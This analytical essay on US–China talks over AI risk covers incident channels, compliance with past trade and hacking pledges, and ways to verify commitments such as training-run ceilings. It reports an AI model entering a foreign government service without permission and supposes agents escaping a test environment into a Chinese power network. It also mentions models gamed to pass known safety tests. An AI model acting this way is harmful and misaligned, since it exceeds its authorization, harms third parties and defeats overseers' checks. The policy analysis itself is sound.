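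Chinese scholars have also said more than officials about misuse. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counts the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing AI risks. The Chinese announcement after the May summit did not mention the subject, although Bessent had called it the main purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", which could cover almost any safety risk. Beijing's interest in preventing misuse is still plausible, because criminals could use a capable model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

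The evidence is mixed on how much Beijing wants relief from chip export controls. Mark Beall wrote in Townhall (2026) that Chinese advisers and laboratory directors raised the controls first when he met them. A Fudan University analysis of the May summit also discussed chips first. In April Guo urged Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), but he was answering accusations that Chinese companies had taken American laboratories' intellectual property, so his remark is weak evidence that Beijing wants chips. By May, however, MLex found Beijing in less of a hurry for relief, and Chinese officials have since kept most approved H200s out of the mainland.

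Beijing probably wants Washington to lift its restrictions and Chinese companies to avoid depending on any one American chip. The people Beall met also complained about blacklists and rented computing power. If this reading is right, Beijing might care more about getting a Chinese company off a blacklist than about another batch of H200 licences.

### Where the interests meet

| Topic | What Washington wants | What Beijing wants | How far they agree |
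|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | To keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, whether the models are open or closed | To prevent attacks without new restrictions on open models | Interests overlap on the aim, and conflict over open models |
| AI incidents | Notice of incidents that threaten national security | Mutual warnings, so that neither side mistakes a malfunction for an attack | Interests overlap |
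| Military use | Human involvement in major operations, according to Bessent | Human control of AI in general, and risk prevention in military AI | Mostly only the words match, except on nuclear weapons |
| Model testing | To exchange methods, and to spread American standards | To exchange methods as equals | Interests overlap on technique, and conflict over whose standards apply |
| Limits on development | None that would slow American companies | None that would lock in second place | Both resist limits, though each would gain if only the other slowed down |

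Incidents are the easiest topic because neither government has to slow its own companies to warn the other. In New York, Washington proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident that "rises up to a national security level", according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xinhua's brief account of the meeting mentioned AI without giving details, yet Beijing agreed to a channel within a week. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported, and Xiao has warned of the same danger.

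Misuse looks like an equally promising topic, except where it involves open-weight models. Bessent told Axios that he expected to discuss both open and closed models. Cai does not want open-source models treated as a security problem, and China's leading companies have gained much of their following by releasing such models. A pledge to keep dangerous tools from terrorists would be popular in both capitals, but American officials would take it to mean that some Chinese models should not be published.

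Both governments can endorse human control of military AI while meaning different things by it. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting in June that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University. He also said that China prioritized preventing risks, which is compatible with extensive automation. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on red lines, develop detailed methods for assessing the risks, and bring Britain, France and Russia into the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. This would define human control more precisely than Bessent's version does.

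Washington would find it harder than Beijing to commit its companies to testing. In May the White House assured technology companies that submitting new models for federal review would be strictly voluntary, whereas China already requires registration and testing. A Chinese official could therefore promise that Chinese laboratories would run a particular test, but Bessent could promise only to ask American laboratories to do so. The two countries could still teach each other how to detect deceptive behavior in models, though they would be more likely to quarrel if Washington presented the resulting methods as an American standard for China to adopt.

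On present evidence, neither government wants limits on AI development, the most ambitious kind of AI risk deal, so the obstacle is more than a disagreement over terms. Trump's "hoax" remark and Guo's warning about fear-mongering came on the same day, two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two governments to use their September talks to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. The Trump administration had already rejected the idea, citing the race with China. Xi says more in favour of rules than Trump, and he called for shared technical standards in a July speech. But rules on labelling, safety tests or access for poorer countries would not necessarily slow development.

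### Telling concern from bargaining

A government can fear AI and still seek concessions for agreeing to discuss it. The useful question is whether it would adopt a safety measure even if the other side offered nothing in return. Its statements seldom answer this, because a government that only wanted concessions would say the same things.

To illustrate which evidence would help, suppose an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to be sincere in this sense or to be only bargaining.

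| What Beijing does | Chance if sincere | Chance if only bargaining | Observer's new estimate that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for human control of AI | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Keeps meeting after Washington tightens chip controls | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Reports an embarrassing Chinese AI accident without being asked | 30% | 3% | 91% |

The new estimate is the first chance divided by the sum of both chances. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from Xi's words in Shenzhen, but would learn a great deal from a voluntary report, because a bargainer would hardly ever make one. The middle case is close to the present situation, since Xi called for closer coordination just after Washington had tightened its controls, although the promised November session apparently did not take place. A session held before Washington offered any new relief would be evidence of sincerity, while a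 Chinese demand for chip licences as a condition of the next session would be strong evidence against it.

Beijing's choice of delegates would also help show what it wants from the talks. Diplomats led its side in Geneva, and trade officials did in New York. If Beijing sent people who test models and let them answer questions about those models, it would be giving up some control over the conversation to learn something. The clearest sign would be Chinese regulators holding back a popular Chinese model because it had failed a safety test, without the US offering anything in return.

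The same tests apply to Washington. Bessent's talk of shared risks would be more convincing if he promptly told Beijing about the next American model to escape its operators' control, or if the administration required American laboratories to run the tests it recommends to Chinese ones. A longer American lead would be a harder test. The administration would use the extra time to slow its own companies if it mainly wanted safety, but would see even less reason to negotiate if it mainly wanted to win.

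## Whether the promises would be kept, and who could tell

Trump and Xi have signed no treaty on AI, so any promise they make would depend on later decisions by officials and companies in both countries. Three earlier promises offer some guide. China bought far less than it agreed to in a 2020 trade deal. It met the first soybean target set at Busan, but late. Its hackers stole fewer American trade secrets around the time of a 2015 pledge against such theft, though the pledge may not have been the reason.

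### Three earlier promises

In January 2020, during Trump's first term, the United States and China signed the Phase One trade agreement. China agreed to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, at least $200 billion more than at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that it bought only $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of that total, The Jakarta Post (2022) reported. Purchases of farm goods reached 83 per cent of their target, according to Mullen's *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’*.

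The 57 per cent figure makes the agreement look more successful than it was, because the target included trade that already existed. If China had repeated its 2017 purchases, it would have bought $302.4 billion, or 60 per cent of the target. It bought less than that, so Bown concluded that it had bought none of the extra $200 billion. Compliance with an AI commitment could be misleading in a similar way. If China promised not to train models larger than its laboratories could build anyway, it would keep the promise without changing its behaviour.

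Bown told The Diplomat (2022) that the target was unrealistic from the start, and he did not blame the whole failure on bad faith. Boeing's trouble with the 737 MAX had stopped aircraft sales before the signing, and tariffs had already cut American car exports. But Phase One had advantages that no AI promise yet has, including a signed text, a dispute procedure and customs data that anyone could check.

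The soybean purchases promised at Busan went better, partly because Washington moved the deadline. China was supposed to buy 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and had bought about two-thirds of that by then, according to Fortune (2025). In December Trade Representative Greer extended the deadline to the end of the "growing season". Traders reported in late January that Chinese buyers had reached the target. By 30 April, American government data showed 11.8 million tonnes bought and 10.6 million shipped, according to CSIS's *How Might the Trump-Xi Summit Impact U.S. Farmers?*

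China also looks likely to come close to the 25 million tonnes of soybeans due in 2026, although that is less than its past average of 29 million a year. Its other farm purchases are much weaker. In May the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion a year of other American farm products through 2028. Beijing never formally confirmed this, and the industry doubts that China will meet the 2026 target, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026). By early November, no sales of American wheat or corn to China had been reported for the current marketing year (Good, 2026, *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*).

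China has kept buying soybeans, even though a grain analyst told Fortune at the end of 2025 that he could not confirm from China's side any pledge beyond the first 12 million tonnes. So Chinese confirmation alone does not explain which promises China keeps. The soybean promise was probably easier to carry out than a dollar figure covering many products because it specified a single crop and a fixed tonnage.

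The Busan texts also differed by one word. The White House wrote that China would suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had announced "since" 4 March 2025, while the Chinese document removed those imposed "on" that date. CSIS found that an additional 10 per cent tariff therefore stayed in force, and each government could claim to have followed its own text. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen has no published text at all, which leaves even more room for such disagreements.

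The 2015 pledge is the closest of the three to an AI commitment, because it restricted secret activity on computers. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. The American security company FireEye then studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into American organisations' networks.

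Break-ins began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. They fell further just before Xi's visit to Washington. FireEye thought this second drop might have been arranged to avoid bad publicity. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge.

Observers disagreed about what had caused the decline. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, interpreted FireEye's report as giving most of the credit to Xi, who had brought military hacking under central control and punished officials for using state resources for themselves. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Fortune (2016) that three kinds of American pressure had contributed: public exposure in 2013, the indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014 and the threat of sanctions shortly before the pledge. An account of FireEye's research in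 The Cipher Brief put more weight on the agreement, describing a "precipitous, though not complete" decline that coincided with it. The decline began before the pledge, so the pledge could not have started it, but it probably reinforced it.

Despite the improvement, a senior American official was still unwilling in June 2016 to say that China was fully complying. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and said their campaign broke the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so a threat of further economic punishment was probably less effective.

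| Promise | Result | How it resembles an AI commitment | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One, 2020 | 57% of the target; none of the extra purchases | Trump wanted a large figure to announce | Customs data showed the shortfall; partial compliance still had value |
| Busan soybeans, 2025 | First target nearly met by April 2026, after an extension | The two leaders agreed it, and officials carried it out | Easy to count; China needed soybeans anyway |
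| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Fewer break-ins, but later American accusations of a breach | Secret activity, a disputed definition and a promise without a treaty | Victims could sometimes detect a breach on their own networks |

Partial compliance is worth less for limits on AI development than for purchases. If China buys 83 per cent of the farm goods it promised, American farmers still receive 83 per cent of the money. But a laboratory that respects a ceiling on training in five runs out of six may, in the sixth, produce the model the ceiling was meant to prevent. China's record on purchases therefore cannot be used as the probability of compliance in the earlier worked example, where Washington needed to be more than 80 per cent confident that China would comply.

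### What binds a leader without a treaty

A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Without a treaty, Trump could still be held to a promise by his personal stake in it, the need to face Xi again, agencies that have made it part of their routine, and fear of what China would do if he broke it. Xi faces similar pressures.

Trump has a fairly clear personal stake in the AI talks, since Bessent said the president had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A leader who has praised a deal has a motive to overlook breaches of it. Greer's extension of the soybean deadline was sensible, since the harvest season had passed its peak, but it also spared Trump an argument over the deal two months after he had announced it. If Chinese laboratories broke an AI promise, the White House might be similarly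 reluctant to say so.

Frequent meetings encourage compliance because neither leader wants a quarrel just before a summit. China Economic Review's *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit* (2026) reported that China bought about 1 million tonnes of soybeans in a single week in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The drop in hacking before Xi's 2015 visit fits this pattern. Compliance timed to summits suits purchases, which China can bunch together, better than AI safety, because a model can escape at any time. The leaders may also meet less often in 2027, because neither country hosts the APEC or G20 summit that year.

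Agencies can keep a promise going when leaders lose interest. The US Department of Agriculture publishes soybean sales every week, so officials notice a shortfall without anyone ordering an inquiry. Neither country has an agency publicly responsible for tracking the other's AI commitments. Creating a joint body would meet resistance in the White House. After the September summit, science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Kratsios might well object to foreign inspectors in American laboratories, even though an inspection arrangement between two countries is not global governance.

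Each government can also punish the other, as the tariffs and rare-earth controls of 2025 showed. Retaliation works well against a broken purchase promise but could backfire on the incident channel. If Washington threatened new tariffs whenever Beijing failed to report an AI accident on time, a Chinese official who learned of an accident three weeks late would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The two governments would do better to punish concealment and be lenient about late reports.

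Retaliation also depends on discovering the breach, and the shorter a deal is expected to last, the better the chance of discovery has to be. For illustration, suppose that keeping a commitment is worth 1 unit to a government in each round, and that cheating adds another 2. The deal has a probability *s* of surviving into the next round for reasons unrelated to cheating, and ends if the other side discovers a breach, which happens with probability *c* in each round. A government that always complies can expect a total of 1/(1 − *s*). One that always cheats can expect 3/(1 − *s*(1 − *c*)). Compliance is at least as good when

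*c* ≥ 2(1 − *s*)/*s*

| Chance that the deal survives each round | Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 67% | 100% |

If the chance that cooperation survives falls below two-thirds, even certain discovery would not deter cheating, because the cheater has too little future cooperation to lose. A commitment tied to a truce that the governments renew for two months at a time would therefore need much better checking than one both expected to last for years.

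### How long an AI deal might last

The most immediate problem is that the truce expires on 10 January 2027. The tariff cuts agreed in September had still not taken effect by mid-November, and Beijing said further farm purchases depended on them. Washington warned Beijing over rare earths and farm goods, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Good. Each government can therefore blame the other if purchases fall short.

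The AI dialogue has no published link to the truce, so it would not automatically end in January. But a return to high tariffs would leave Bessent and He Lifeng little time for AI. They could protect the incident channel by giving it a separate text with no expiry date and naming officials outside the trade negotiations to run it.

The Democrats' midterm victory puts a different constraint on Trump. The new Congress meets on 3 January, a week before the truce expires. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat who objected to bargaining with export controls, will have more influence in it. Many Democrats might welcome an agreement on AI incidents or testing. They are more likely to attack a deal that gives China better chips, and they would have some Republican support, since members such as Brian Mast and John Moolenaar have also fought chip sales.

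Congress cannot easily stop Trump by itself. He can veto a bill to restrict chip exports, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Bills that have not become law by 3 January lapse, including the House's remote-access bill unless the Senate acts first. The new Congress would have to start again, although Washington's November rule already covers much of what that bill would.

Even a bill that failed could weaken a bargain over chips. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether licences that Trump promised in January would survive until the chips were ready to ship. The proposal for Congress to review individual licences would make his promise even less reliable, but it could also help him negotiate, because he could truthfully tell Xi that Congress would not accept more. An AI risk deal that did not involve chips would avoid most of these problems. CNA's *Warm embrace,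 fragile truce* (2026) lists the changing politics in Washington among the threats to the détente, along with the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal.

Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, about three weeks after the soybean promise ends. Xi faces no fixed limit on his time in power, so Beijing has to consider whether the next American president would honour a deal that rested on Trump's word. There is reason to doubt it, since Trump abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, which Obama had made without Senate approval, and in his second term let Biden's AI dialogue with China lapse.

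Some commitments survive a change of president more easily than others. The Moscow–Washington hotline lasted through the rest of the Cold War because every new leader could see its use and it cost almost nothing to maintain. An AI incident channel could last for the same reasons. A limit on training would be far more vulnerable, since American companies would press each new administration to lift it, and a president who distrusted China would be inclined to agree.

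### Five commitments, from easier to harder to check

The table ranks five possible commitments by how confident one government could be that the other was complying. Ranking them by how much each would reduce the danger would produce a different order.

| Commitment | What a breach would look like | Who could see it | What would have to be disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchanging testing methods | Sending useless or outdated tests | The government that receives them | Test procedures and some results |
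| 2. Warning of AI incidents | Silence, or a warning that comes too late | The victim, if the incident reaches another country; otherwise the laboratory's staff | What happened, when, and which systems were involved |
| 3. Limiting large training runs | A run above the ceiling, or an undeclared data centre | Satellites and inspectors; monitoring devices, once they exist | Where the chips are and what they were used for |
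| 4. Securing model weights | Poor protection, a concealed theft or a deliberate leak | The company's security staff; sometimes only the thief | Security measures, which would also help a spy |
| 5. Keeping humans in military decisions | Software that attacks without approval, or approval that is only a formality | Members of the military unit | Command procedures and weapons records |

If one government shares a method for testing AI models, the other can try it on its own model and see whether the test finds anything. The receiving government cannot easily tell whether the sender uses the same test at home. Sharing the exact questions is also risky, because a laboratory could train its model to pass them without making it safer. The two governments could instead share the procedure and each keep its own questions secret.

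Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of exchange in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They judged research areas by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They found shared protocols and verification research potentially suitable for cooperation. American and Chinese engineers could therefore work together on inspection tools before their governments agree on what to inspect, which would make a later agreement quicker to carry out.

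**Incident warnings.** A government can discover that the other failed to warn it only if it learns of the incident some other way. A foreign company may notice when AI agents break into its systems, but if agents escape inside a laboratory and the staff recapture them, outsiders may never know. A promise to warn of incidents that cross the border would therefore be much easier to check than a promise to warn of every serious loss of control, though the broader promise may give earlier notice of a dangerous model.

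A ceiling on the size of training runs would require more disclosure than any other commitment on the list, but inspectors could at least count the machines involved. Suppose the ceiling were 10²⁶ operations. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a laboratory used 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 100,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about 29 days, 10,000 chips in about 290 days, and 1,000 chips in about eight years. A laboratory in a hurry would therefore need a very large site. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips would draw more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies.

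A satellite can reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking this by having chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The laboratory would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat short sections of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a laboratory had used 10 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who picked 29 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that had been used. If it had used only 1 per cent, they would need to pick 299 for the same chance.

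This sampling would miss any chips that a laboratory never declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggest overlapping methods, so that another might catch a cheat who defeated one. They describe six, which draw on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower protection. They think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested against attack.

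American export controls would make it harder to count China's chips, because a Chinese company that had smuggled Nvidia chips could not declare them to inspectors without admitting how it got them. Washington would have to choose between punishing the company and getting an accurate count. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would help the inspectors, but it would reward smuggling, and Congress would probably oppose it. The chips that Huawei makes are a separate gap in the count, because Washington has no sales records for them.

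A ceiling would also need revision as methods improved. If laboratories learned to get the same ability from half as many operations, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow models as capable as those that once needed 2 × 10²⁶. Checking the number of operations would therefore become a less and less reliable way to judge the danger.

**Model weights.** If a company breaks a promise to keep a model's weights secret by publishing them, the breach is easy to see. Theft can be harder to detect, because the owner still has the original and might not notice that it was copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

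An inspector who examined a laboratory's defences would learn how to get past them, and each government suspects the other of being the most likely thief. Neither country will therefore let the other's inspectors into its server rooms any time soon. Each government could appoint its own auditors and share a short summary of their findings, but the other would have to take the summary largely on trust.

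**Human involvement in military decisions.** Bessent's reported understanding is the hardest of the five to check, although it sounds the simplest. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Even a complete record of an officer approving every strike would not show whether the officer had time to consider them.

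Armies will not open their targeting systems to a rival to show that they are keeping a promise. They could publish their rules on human approval and explain how they train officers to refuse a machine's recommendation. That would give the other government something to discuss, but it would not prove that the rules are followed. Compliance with the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is just as hard to verify, but neither government has much reason to break it.

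FireEye met a similar difficulty in 2016. Some of the groups it studied stole navigation technology that could have served military, security or commercial ends. Only theft for commercial ends would have broken the pledge, and an investigator could not tell the purpose without knowing what the thieves did with the data. An AI promise that depends on purpose or judgement would cause arguments for the same reason. A promise that sets a number, such as operations or hours, is easier to enforce, even if the number is a poor measure of the danger.

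### One alert, from detection to reply

The incident channel is the closest of these commitments to existing, so its practical gaps matter most. Suppose that on a Friday in February 2027, AI agents being tested at an American laboratory escape their test environment and enter a Chinese electricity company's network.

At 6 pm on Friday in San Francisco, which is 10 am on Saturday in Beijing, an engineer notices connections to unfamiliar servers. The engineer does not yet know whether the agents made the connections or a human intruder used the laboratory's computers. Within an hour the laboratory stops the agents, but it cannot say what they left behind.

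The laboratory must now decide whether the episode is serious enough to report, with no agreed definition of what counts. EconoTimes describes a case that shows how hard a definition will be to write. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident was minor if judged by the harm done, but the model's behaviour was alarming because it had entered a foreign government's system without permission.

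A treaty on nuclear accidents offers one model for deciding which incidents to report. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed in 1986 to notify one another of accidents that release, or may release, radioactive material across a border and could affect another country's safety. An AI equivalent could cover any unauthorised entry by an AI system into a network in the other country that might affect safety or essential services. The electricity company case would qualify even if the power supply was not interrupted, but the Australian statistics service case probably would not. Negotiators who wanted early notice of strange behaviour would therefore need a broader rule.

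By 9 pm the laboratory wants to tell Washington, but it is unclear which office to call. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, CAISI knows how to test models, and other agencies respond to cyberattacks. On the Chinese side, whoever answers would need to understand a technical message and reach the electricity company, the security services and the armed forces on a Saturday afternoon, and a trade official might not be able to do any of this quickly.

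Washington must then decide how sure it has to be before it sends a warning. Suppose American laboratories see 50 suspicious events a year, of which two turn out to be real escapes into China. If Washington reported all 50 immediately, Beijing would receive 48 false alarms and might stop paying attention. If it waited two weeks for proof each time, the warnings would be accurate, but Chinese investigators might already have blamed the American military. The two governments have not announced any deadlines, but they could solve much of this problem by requiring a short notice within, say, 12 hours that a system may be affected and a fuller account within a week.

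The first notice could be brief. Washington might give the time of the suspected entry, the addresses of the servers the agents used and the name of the electricity company. It might also confirm that the laboratory had stopped the agents. Chinese engineers could use those details to look for the intrusion and check whether the warning was true.

Washington would want to hold back other details. If the agents had got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full explanation would help the Chinese company fix it, but would also show Chinese intelligence how to attack every American company using the same software. Washington could first offer a temporary defence, such as a list of connections to block, and explain the flaw once the software's maker had released a fix. The governments would need to agree on such a sequence beforehand, or Beijing might take the missing details as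 evidence of a cover-up.

Beijing also risks revealing how well it can monitor its own networks if it confirms the intrusion. If it says that it found nothing, Washington cannot tell whether the agents failed to get in or the Chinese investigators missed them. Beijing could still reply usefully by saying only that it has received the warning, who will handle it, and whether it needs urgent help. It could also promise not to retaliate for a fixed period while both sides investigate, which would be the most valuable part of the exchange if its armed forces were already on alert.

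In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two governments lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A drill would be an easy way to start one. Officials could send a fictional alert at an inconvenient hour and record who answers and how long the reply takes.
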